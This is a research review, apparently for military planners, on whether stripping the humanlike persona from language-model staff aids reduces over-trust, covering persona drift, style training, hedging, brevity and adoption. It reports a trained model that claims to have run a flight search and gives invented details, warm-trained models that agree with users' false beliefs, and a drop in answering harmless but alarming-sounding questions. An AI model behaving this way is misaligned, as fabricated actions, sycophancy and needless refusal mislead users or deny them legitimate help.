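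In the most relevant test, reported in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) instructed three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) to be helpful but "cold", meaning distant, emotionally restrained and free of empathy, flattery and humanlike wording. Each model then replied in 100 scripted conversations about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health, each with 100 user messages. A separate language model, calibrated against human ratings, scored the replies. Reani and colleagues conclude that a model's return to its default manner is an observable sign of the provider's control over how the model communicates.

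Staff work might produce less drift than these conversations did. One of the four subjects was mental health, which calls for unusual kindness, and few planners will exchange 100 messages about one fuel state. The simulated users also followed fixed scripts, so they could not object to a sympathetic reply, as an irritated officer could. Newer models may follow a system prompt more faithfully. Even so, a style that looks right in a five-minute demonstration may not last through a twelve-hour shift in the same chat window.

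*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three models drifted from the ordinary assistant persona during conversations. Conversations about philosophy and therapy produced the most drift, while those about coding, which resembles staff work more than therapy does, generally remained stable. This offers only limited reassurance about a stripped style, which tries to leave that persona behind. A model that settled back into being a polite, helpful assistant would count as stable on this measure.

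Reminders help a model keep to its assigned persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with ADHD, and the researchers tracked how well they kept up the symptoms. Sending the full description again reduced drift by 35–38% compared with doing nothing, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The most successful method used a second model to read the latest messages, identify which behaviours had slipped and write a specific correction. This reduced drift by 87%, but none of the methods eliminated it.

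The 87% probably overstates how well the method works. The second model received item-by-item scores from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to judge success, which showed it exactly what to correct. A distracted student is also a very different persona from a terse fuel planner. Still, the method would be easy to adapt, because a program can check an answer for greetings, sympathy and "I" more easily than for inattention. It could then have the model rewrite any answer that fails before the officer sees it.

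Repeating an instruction takes up space in a model's limited memory. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports a test with a small model that could process only 8,192 tokens, or fragments of words, at a time. The style collapsed at turn 36, when the instruction dropped out of the model's memory along with the oldest messages. Repeating the instruction kept the style but filled the available space by turn 23. Changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, preserved the style without using any of that space. Commercial models can now process far more text, and software can keep the system prompt in place permanently, so losing the instruction in this way is avoidable.

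### Further training

Cheng and colleagues' training method, DumT, also changes the weights. They started with three collections of paired answers in which people or automated raters had preferred one answer to the other, and selected 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score. They then used these pairs to train Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and is small by current standards. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. Training took three hours on a single graphics processor.

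To separate the effect of tone from that of extra training, the researchers trained another copy on 500 pairs chosen at random, without regard to HumT. DumT's answers were significantly less humanlike than those of both this copy and the original model.

However, the answers in each pair differed in more than tone. They usually came from different models, and the more impersonal one was often also more useful. In one pair, a user asked how to change a piece of code. The rejected answer began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one began with a list of methods. A model trained on such pairs learns to be direct and substantive as well as to drop the pleasantries, so DumT does not isolate the effect of removing a persona.

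The researchers checked for damage with RewardBench, a benchmark of paired better and worse answers. The score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the better answer, so guessing would get 50%.

| RewardBench test | Original model | Trained on random pairs | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Chat, easy pairs | 91% | 22% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 54% | 91% | 81% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 72% | 88% | 96% |
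| Answering harmless requests that look dangerous | 74% | 74% | 49% |

The claim that DumT preserves performance is based on a rise in the overall score, but some component scores rose while others fell. On the easy chat pairs, DumT favoured the worse answer 88% of the time. Cheng and colleagues explain that the "better" answers in the Chat set tend to be more humanlike, with openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!", so a model that favours answers without pleasantries scores lower. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because training on random pairs had already reduced the score on these pairs to 22%.

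The same reasoning casts doubt on some of the gains. In the mathematics test, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A model could do well on this test by avoiding "I", without understanding any mathematics. RewardBench therefore cannot show whether the change in tone preserved the content of DumT's answers.

The last row of the table is more worrying for a military user, because these tests contain innocent questions with alarming words in them, as military questions often have. DumT's score fell from 74% to 49%, while training on random pairs left the score unchanged, so the selection for impersonal tone probably caused the fall. The benchmark measures which of two answers a model favours, so the lower score does not prove that DumT would refuse more requests in use. Anyone who trains a staff tool this way should check whether it still answers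 routine military questions, such as where to store ammunition.

A lower score guarantees little, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. A user asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna. The original model said it would be happy to help and would use a flight search engine. DumT left out the courtesy, claimed to have searched already, and listed a Ryanair flight with exact times and a price of €69.99. The paper describes no connection to a search engine, so the details were probably invented. The annotator preferred DumT's answer because it was "less wordy". In the inventory's terms, the training had removed the customer-service language but left the claim to have done something, which is more dangerous.

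Cheng and colleagues tested DumT on single prompts, so it is unclear whether the tone would last through a long conversation. *DIAL* (2026) suggests that it might not without suitable training. DIAL adjusts a model's internal activity to keep a chosen trait in its answers, and its developers trained it on single replies. When the trait was specified only once, DIAL preserved it better than a prompt did, but its overall score had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version trained on long texts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49. When the developers restated the trait at every turn, prompting and DIAL together worked best. A staff tool could use both methods, but only if its operator had access to the model's weights or the vendor agreed to do the training. The models on GenAI.mil belong to commercial suppliers, so most military users can rely only on prompts.

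### The interface

A designer can remove an avatar, a voice or the speech bubbles of a chat window without changing the model. These changes stay constant because the program draws the same screen every time, and they do not affect the content of the answers. The evidence on their value is mixed. Speech raised accuracy ratings in the studies by Cohn and colleagues, but in the simulated drone strikes participants deferred to a text box almost as much as to a talking humanoid.

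A form offers more control. The program can prompt the model to fill in separate fields for the estimate, source, missing data and recommendation, and display only those fields. The form has no field for a greeting, and an empty "missing data" field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. If each request starts afresh, the tone can't drift over a long conversation. The model could still write "I'm so sorry, but..." inside a field, and officers could no longer freely ask follow-up questions. No study in this group has tested such a form.

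Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed people ten answers to the same question at once. Language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question, but a chat window displays just one, as a person would. The researchers reasoned that no human could write ten answers simultaneously and that the disagreements between them would reveal the model's workings. Nineteen people at a university, nearly all graduate students, considered one question each. They saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours.

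The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, workload or anthropomorphism. However, with 19 participants, the study could have missed a substantial effect, and most participants were not inclined to anthropomorphise anyway. The interviews suggest the effect may also differ from person to person. After seeing the disagreements, one participant decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another found the variety "very lifelike", and a third pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would also give different answers.

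Several participants used agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy, which is risky. One logic puzzle asked which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who is the youngest in her family and has a brother. Eight of the ten answers in the paper's illustration begin by naming Keira, the oldest in hers. An officer who went with the majority would be wrong, and probably more confident than after reading one answer.

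### How the tool is introduced

An organisation also influences how people think of a tool before they use it, through training courses, announcements and the name on the icon. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested this on American adults without specialist knowledge of computing. Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools for particular tasks, or as potential companions. A fourth group watched no video.

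In the first experiment, 470 people rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else, but they did not report more trust. Their trust in the models' output averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people who had watched the tool video. Calling a chatbot a tool may therefore make people less likely to see a mind in it but more likely to trust its output, which suggests that anthropomorphism and over-trust are separate problems.

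The second experiment measured the behavior of 604 people. They answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two options, after reading an answer and explanation from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of its explanations contained contradictions, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. But the machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. After watching it, they agreed with 87% of consistent answers and 57% of inconsistent ones, a gap of 30 points, compared with about 23 points across all the groups.

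This result is promising for such an easy measure, since the wariness was selective. But contradictory answers in this experiment were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so rejecting more of them did not necessarily reduce mistakes. In ordinary use, a contradiction may be a better sign that something is wrong.

The result also depends on whether users can see the contradiction. One of Theta's answers included the claim that scuba diving is possible at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by an explanation that diving in the area is completely banned. An editor who cut the reply to "Scuba diving at Port Royal: possible" would have removed the only sign that the answer was unreliable.

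## Can a terse, impersonal answer mislead in its own way?

A terse, impersonal answer can mislead, most clearly when shortening it removes a sign of doubt or a correction of the user's mistake. The evidence that impersonal wording by itself makes people defer to a machine is weaker and mostly indirect. One large experiment on hedges recorded what civilians decided, but the main studies of brevity and warmth measured whether language models answered correctly, without involving users.

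### Why plain output may look more reliable

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar gave the name "machine heuristic" to the mental shortcut of believing output because a machine produced it. The shortcut works well for a fuel gauge, which measures what it displays. A language model that prints "Fuel remaining: 36 hours" composes that line from whatever records it received, but on a screen it looks much like a gauge reading.

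Dzindolet and colleagues described a related expectation, that automation will perform almost perfectly. People who hold it tend to rely heavily on an aid at first and lose faith in it once they see it fail. But a bare figure gives them little to check, so they may not notice the failure. An estimate with its reasoning may mention a convoy that the officer knows never arrived, which gives the officer a reason to doubt the estimate.

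Ordinary readers also seem to associate machines with accuracy. In the study that collected the 28 edits, participants saw mistakes as human, which Cheng and colleagues connect with automation bias, the tendency to expect machines not to make mistakes. If they are right, correcting the spelling in a wrong answer may make it more believable.

Low HumT scores are strongly linked to high implied status, which is another reason for concern. Cheng and colleagues measured status much as they measured humanlike tone, by comparing how probable a text was after "He commanded", "He proclaimed" or "He demanded" with how probable it was after "He pleaded", "He mentioned" or "He asked". A high status score therefore means the text resembles the words of someone in charge. They did not test whether readers would follow the text, so it is an inference that higher implied status leads to over-trust.

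The inference is plausible in an organisation built on rank, but there is evidence against it. In the air-traffic-control game described earlier, players accepted more recommendations from humanlike teammates with low rank. Cheng and colleagues expect over-trust to come from warmth and closeness, which are more common in humanlike text. Their vocabulary analysis also suggests that brevity and impersonal wording may have opposite effects on how much status a text conveys. Texts with high status scores tended to have more words and longer sentences, while those with low scores used "I" and question marks more often. A short answer without "I" might therefore sound no more commanding than the chatty answer it replaced.

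The two experiments partly support the machine heuristic. People reported more trust after the "tool" introductory video than after the "companion" one, and in the simulated drone strikes, people who adopted the machine's verdict were more confident when it came from the text box than when it came from the humanoid. But neither experiment found that people accepted the plainer machine's answers more often. Plain presentation may make people surer of a machine's answer without making them more likely to accept it.

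Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list two kinds of style that may encourage over-reliance. One is a humanlike manner, including empathy and offers of help. The other, which they call expert mimicry, includes citations, a structured layout and assertive phrasing. A designer who replaces a chat with a form showing an estimate and its source removes much of the humanlike manner but may add to the appearance of expertise. Their article reviews other people's research and does not test the effect of such a replacement. They also point out that people take an unhedged statement as a confident one, so deleting a hedge changes the message.

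### Doubt with and without "I"

The way an answer expresses doubt can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". Two impersonal phrases had the same rates as their first-person equivalents, with 4% for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. That is too few to detect a small effect of the pronoun, but enough to show the much larger effect of expressing doubt.

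A rule against "I" could delete many warnings of uncertainty, because models often express doubt in the first person. *Relying on the Unreliable* collected expressions of uncertainty from chat models, in which "I'm not sure" occurred 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, directly tested whether a warning is less effective when it is worded impersonally. They recruited 404 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and asked each eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Its text came from Microsoft's Copilot, and it answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could also use any other source.

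One group saw plain answers beginning with "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no search engine.

| Average result | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the search engine | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
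| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | No data |
| Wish to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | No data |

The 58.4% in the last column is how often people who didn't see the search engine's answer gave the same answer themselves. They did slightly better than everyone else because the search engine was wrong half the time, so the experiment is little evidence of how useful a better one would be.

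Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, and they did so on all four measures. But Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy between the two kinds of hedge, so the results do not establish that "I'm not sure" protects users and "It's not clear" does not. The impersonal hedge may well have a similar effect that was too small for this experiment to establish.

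A further analysis separates right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers from unhedged ones. Because there were only two options, the results can be given as the share of the search engine's answers that participants agreed with.

| Answers participants saw | Agreement when wrong | Agreement when right |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges group | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% |
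| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 83.1% |

Both groups agreed with hedged wrong answers at similar rates, 48% and 52%. They differed more on wrong answers without a hedge. People who had seen "I'm not sure" on some answers agreed with these less often, while people who had seen "It's not clear" agreed with them as often as people who saw no hedges. First-person doubt may have made participants more careful with the search engine in general. The impersonal hedge mainly affected the answers it was attached to, lowering agreement with wrong ones by about 15 percentage points and with right ones by about 12.

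That loss of right answers is partly due to the study's design, because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges regardless of whether an answer was correct. If a model expressed doubt mostly when it was wrong, a hedge that affected only the doubtful answers would make trust better calibrated. The figures come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so they are only tentative evidence of how the hedges work.

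The two hedges also differed in more than the pronoun. The first-person versions sometimes continued with "I would guess" or "I'd guess that", while the impersonal versions always continued with "it seems like". "Guess" sounds less certain than "seems", so the weaker wording could explain part of any advantage for the first person. A designer could reproduce that wording without "I" by writing "best guess".

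Participants also explained the doubt differently depending on the hedge. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. In a staff summary, "It is unclear whether the bridge is open" could mean that two reports conflict or that the model never received the engineers' report. The officer needs to know which, because only the second problem has an easy solution. If the summary said "Engineer report missing", which is impersonal and shorter than either hedge, the officer would know what to ask for.

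Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how humanlike the search engine seemed. On a five-point scale, ratings were 3.07 without hedges, 3.00 with first-person hedges and 3.13 with impersonal ones. Many readers in the study of edits deleted expressions of doubt to make the text less humanlike. In this experiment, doing so would have made users more likely to accept the system's mistakes without making the system seem less human.

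Hedges are a limited safeguard, since participants still agreed with about half of the wrong answers that carried one. Hedging some answers can also make the others look safer than they are. One participant explained, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The table shows no increase in agreement with wrong answers that lacked a hedge, but the risk could grow if an aid is reliable enough that users learn an answer without a hedge is usually correct.

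### When brevity removes the correction

Asking a model to be brief can change the content of its answer as well as the length. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, examined this with a benchmark called Phare. *Phare* (2025) describes factual checks and adversarial tests for hallucination, which is false or misleading content that a model generates. The tests cover ordinary questions and tasks in which the model uses software tools. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), published on Giskard's website, reports the first results, which cover leading models from eight AI developers.

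Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable on facts. Giskard, as quoted by DIGIT, reported "a 20% drop in hallucination resistance" in the worst cases. That could mean a fall from 80% to 60%, for example, or from 80% to 64%, and either would matter in staff work.

According to ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations*, Giskard argues that a demand for brevity makes it difficult for a model to challenge a false assumption, because a good rebuttal often needs room for an explanation. Suppose an officer asks, "In one line, when does the northern bridge reopen?" but that bridge never closed, and the closure report concerned a different crossing. "Reopens 0600 Thursday" fits the request, but a useful reply has to correct the mistake and explain the confusion between the two bridges.

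The Decoder adds that many of the models also hallucinated more when users phrased their prompts in an overly confident tone. This combination should worry headquarters staff, who learn to write short, firm messages. A planner who types "Confirm route clear, one line" uses both kinds of wording that made errors more likely.

The results date from April 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models of that period, so the figures are not a forecast for the models now on military portals. A staff considering a terse format could repeat the test on its own model in an afternoon. It would need questions with known answers, some based on false assumptions, and would ask each one twice, with and without an instruction to be brief.

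The Phare result applies to one way of making answers short. A designer could instead let the model write a full answer, which gives it room to reject the question, and have a second step condense that answer for display. The second step could still cut the rejection, so the display format would need a field for problems with the question. Both suggestions are untested.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to cut explanations that only add length, but not to cut a sentence that corrects the user, and a word limit could remove either.

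### The accuracy of warm and cold models

The strongest evidence for an unfriendly style concerns the models' own errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model.

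The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions, 500 from each of three tests and 125 from the test on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and they checked its marking against human judgements.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
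| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

These increases are substantial, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. They are smaller than the "+10 to +30 percentage points" in the article's abstract, which is not the average for these unaltered questions. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.4 percentage points.

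The warm models were also more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users' mistaken beliefs. When the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was about 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The military equivalent would be a tired officer who writes that the bridge can surely take the tanks and asks the model to confirm it. The danger with a warm model is that it will wrongly agree, however much or little the officer trusts it.

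The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models explain that the claim is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief. Removing the friendly phrases from that reply would leave the false medical claim in place, in a more sober tone.

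Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13. Qwen and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, while the larger Llama model improved slightly. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, had reported about 90%, but it included only the Qwen and Llama models.

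The cold models were trained on examples that were concise as well as unfriendly, yet they lost little or no accuracy. This is encouraging for a terse, impersonal style, but it seems to conflict with the Phare results. One possible reason is that training on concise examples teaches a model a general way of writing, whereas an instruction to be brief may take priority over everything else in a particular answer. The tests also differ, since Phare was designed to provoke hallucinations.

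Length had little effect on errors in this study. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877. Every extra 100 characters went with an error rate about 0.3 points lower, so the difference in length could explain only about half a point of the warm models' extra errors. That estimate comes from natural variation among answers of a few sentences or more, and it may not hold for a one-line reply, which has no room for a correction.

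For most staffs, the comparison between cold and original models is more relevant than the one between cold and warm. It suggests that making an ordinary model colder won't make it much more accurate, although it avoids the errors that added warmth can bring. How much a commercial model would gain depends on how much warmth its developer has already trained into it, which buyers seldom know.

Standard tests may not reveal that a model agrees too readily with its users. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A procurement office that compared models only on such tests could therefore choose a warm one without noticing the problem. Questions in which the user confidently states something false would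 be a better check.

The researchers also tried system prompts that asked for warmth, without any training. The prompts reduced accuracy less than training did, and less consistently, but it still fell by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model when users stated a wrong belief. The researchers did not test a prompt that asked for a cold manner, which is the option most users of commercial models on a military portal have. The nearest evidence on such prompts, from Phare, suggests it is better to ask for an impersonal tone without also demanding the shortest possible answer.

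## What does a stripped style cost in usability and adoption?

A stripped style could make an aid harder to use, discourage people from using it, or make them so wary that they reject good advice. When people compare single answers, most seem not to miss the pleasantries, but some object strongly when a chatbot they know turns colder. The harm from rejecting advice depends largely on how reliable the aid is. None of the studies measured these effects among military staff using a language model with a stripped style.

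### Effort in use

In the closest thing to a military trial, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) added a language-model assistant to a simulation by the defence contractor CAE (*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*). Ten CAE employees without military experience directed a drone, a patrol boat, a guard and other units to protect a site from intruders, attacks and hazards. Each completed four runs, with and without the assistant, facing either five threats in sequence or 14 that could overlap.

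The assistant printed a suggested next step as the situation changed and answered typed questions. In an average run, participants typed about one question of their own and gave about four yes-or-no replies to offers such as "Would you like a detailed explanation?" Even so, they spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant's window, and they watched the simulation about 25% less than they did without the assistant. When there were 14 threats, the share they investigated fell from 83.6% to 67.1%, or roughly two fewer threats per run, but the share they resolved hardly changed.

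The results only partly support the abstract's claim that the demands on attention worsened perceived workload, usability and trust. Participants felt significantly more time pressure with the assistant. They also rated overall workload higher and usability lower, but neither difference was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to rule out a real effect. Average trust in the assistant fell from 70.0 to 52.5 when there were more threats, but that compares busy runs with quiet ones and doesn't show how working with the assistant differs from working without it.

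The trial did not compare styles, but it gives some reason to think that terse output would reduce effort. Price and colleagues attribute part of the distraction to the dense, full-sentence text participants had to read, along with an unrefined interface and a weak connection to the simulation. Most exchanges were replies to the assistant's own offers, and a button could replace those replies.

Chat may save effort when people have more time. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), an exploratory study, participants generally found a chat interface more useful than a graphical dashboard but had no more confidence in it. They often blamed their own inexperience when they lacked confidence in the dashboard, but with the chatbot they more often blamed the system for being opaque or inconsistent. A headquarters that replaced a chat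 window with a form might therefore hear too few complaints about the form, because people who struggled with it would blame themselves.

A stripped style would probably be harder on inexperienced users than on experienced ones. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of undergraduates, cites earlier work in which conversational interfaces were most useful to people who knew little about the subject or about computers. An experienced logistics officer knows which figure to look up and may lose little from a fixed form, but an officer new to the post may not know what to ask for, and a conversation can help with that.

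### Which answers people prefer

People choosing between two answers show little sign of disliking impersonal ones. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the HumT score, found that across more than 400,000 examples, the answers people preferred were slightly less humanlike on average than the ones they rejected. In the PRISM dataset, where the gap was largest, it did not vary significantly with people's age, gender, race or familiarity with language models.

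The exception was when a PRISM user opened with a greeting. The preferred replies were then 3% more humanlike, though this difference was not significant. The paper contrasts "Hi! How can I help you?" with "State your query.", and users might understandably prefer the first.

The answers in these collections differed in more than tone, so a direct comparison is more informative. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts for which DumT, their retrained model, was clearly more impersonal than the original model. Americans recruited through Prolific preferred DumT's answer for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%, with no winner for the rest. The difference was not significant. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the original could be slightly more popular or DumT considerably more popular.

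Participants' comments suggest that the even split reflects real disagreement. Some liked the original model for being "friendly" or "personable", while others found it "too friendly". Those who preferred DumT often said its answers were less wordy and more to the point, or that they disliked a machine pretending to be sorry.

These results are mildly reassuring about single answers, but choosing between two paragraphs is very different from working with an aid for months. The results also come from a retrained model. Most military users would have to rely on prompts, which produced the "robotic" answers that people disliked.

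### Humanlike machines and the intention to use them

Research on customer service points in the opposite direction. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples covering about 11,000 people and a range of service robots and chatbots. The more humanlike people found a machine, the more they intended to use it (a correlation of 0.35 across 30 results). They also tended to find it more useful (0.32) and easier to use (0.25). The correlation with trust was weaker (0.19) and varied widely between studies.

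A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in people's intentions, which is a meaningful share. But it relates intention to how humanlike people thought the machine was, which a designer only partly controls. People who enjoy using a chatbot may describe it as more humanlike because they enjoy it. The intentions are also only what people said they would do, and the samples predate modern language models.

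When Blut and colleagues put several factors into one statistical model, usefulness had a much stronger link with intention to use (0.71) than ease of use (0.18) or humanlikeness itself (0.12). Humanlikeness also had an indirect link with intention, mainly because people found humanlike machines easier to use. If that pattern held for staff software, an aid could lose its persona and keep most of its users as long as it stayed useful and easy to use.

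The subgroup results are only weak evidence that a stripped style would reduce adoption more in a headquarters than elsewhere. The link between humanlikeness and intention was stronger for services that process information, such as banking (0.49, against 0.30 for other services), and for those the researchers classed as critical, which include hotel booking (0.43 against 0.30). Neither difference held up when they analysed the characteristics together.

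The type of work may also matter. Blut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred humanlike robots for social roles but machinelike ones for investigative roles such as laboratory assistant. *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini, 2025) pooled 62 studies and found that customers generally responded less well to robots than to human staff, but that robots did better than people in services with a practical purpose. That analysis compared robots with people, so it is only indirect evidence about style, but summarising a logistics report is closer to practical, investigative work than to hospitality.

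### When ChatGPT turned colder

Some consumers reacted strongly to the change in a familiar chatbot's manner when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They complained that the new model was less friendly than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and not "warm" enough, The Independent reported. OpenAI soon let paying users switch back, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but less annoying than GPT-4o's. OpenAI then had GPT-5 use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and reported no increase in flattery in its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

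Flattery was a sensitive subject because users had made the opposite complaint four months earlier, objecting that GPT-4o was sucking up to them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*).

OpenAI eventually let people choose a style. In October, Altman said that ChatGPT would act like a friend "only if you want" (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement of the next version, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), acknowledged that preferences on chat style vary between people and between conversations. Users could now select "Professional" or "Efficient", a concise, plain style previously called "Robot". But OpenAI also made the new model warmer by default, so anyone who wanted the plain style had to look for it.

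GPT-5 changed more than the tone, so the complaints do not isolate the effect of coldness. Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which Altman admitted that a fault in the system for choosing between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of a day. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, reports complaints about invented content and missing features as well as the lost personality.

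*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and 6.3% combined attachment with dependence on it for practical tasks. Some users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, and they resented losing it without warning. People who join a protest are not typical users, but a military organisation might face the same two complaints, about losing a model that users were attached to and about disruption to their work.

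Attachment is probably the weaker of the two complaints in a headquarters, where most of the work is paperwork. Attachment could be stronger on deployment if Johnson is right that isolation encourages anthropomorphism. The complaint about disrupted work applies more readily, because a planner who has spent weeks refining prompts would have good reason to be annoyed if the output changed overnight, whatever its tone.

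Officers also have less choice than consumers. A commander can order a staff to use an aid, which makes a collapse in adoption less likely, but an order doesn't ensure that anyone reads the output carefully. GenAI.mil's responses are already something like those of commercial chatbots in manner, so a stripped style would take away something its users are used to, much as GPT-5 did. An organisation could reduce resentment by introducing the plain style with a new tool, or by giving notice before it changes an existing one.

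### An assistant with the commander's persona

At least one army officer wanted more persona than the standard chatbot offered. Major Mike Eads, then executive officer of the US Army's 2d Cavalry Regiment in Germany, used ChatGPT to build an imitation of his commander. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025) says he spent about eight hours answering ChatGPT's questions about how the colonel led and made decisions. He added the colonel's written guidance, standards for staff work and Myers-Briggs personality profile. He named the result D6.1, after the colonel's callsign, Dragoon 6.

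Eads found D6.1 useful because a commander has little time and a staff often has to wait for guidance. It could comment on a draft at any hour. During a command-post exercise, it wrote a mission statement, initial planning guidance and, in under 30 seconds, criteria for comparing courses of action, so the planners could carry on without waiting for the colonel.

Eads reports that the regiment cut its planning time nearly in half, but the persona was only one of several changes. The staff also stopped making PowerPoint slides, had its sections plan at the same time in Maven, and accepted rougher plans in return for speed. Eads built the tool and is enthusiastic about it, and he doesn't report how many errors it made. He names over-reliance on unchecked output as a clear risk.

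Most of the value he describes seems to come from access to the commander's preferences, which an aid can supply without impersonating anyone. Suppose a planner asks whether the commander would accept a river crossing at night. A persona might reply "I'd take that risk", even if the commander has never discussed night crossings. An impersonal aid could print "Guidance of 3 March: accept risk at crossing sites. Night crossings: no guidance found." The planner would still learn what the commander wants, and would also know when to ask the commander directly.

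D6.1 also shows that users may add a persona back. Personnel can build custom agents on GenAI.mil, and anyone who writes an agent's instructions can give it a name and a character. A stripped default would not prevent this unless the organisation also restricted what users could build.

### Good advice rejected

The third drawback is that users can become wary of correct advice too. Another invented aid, like the earlier one, is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations. Users of a chat version accept 95% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. Users of a stripped version accept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. In this example, rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision, and rejecting right advice leads to an error.

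| Invented result | Chat style | Stripped style |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 82 |

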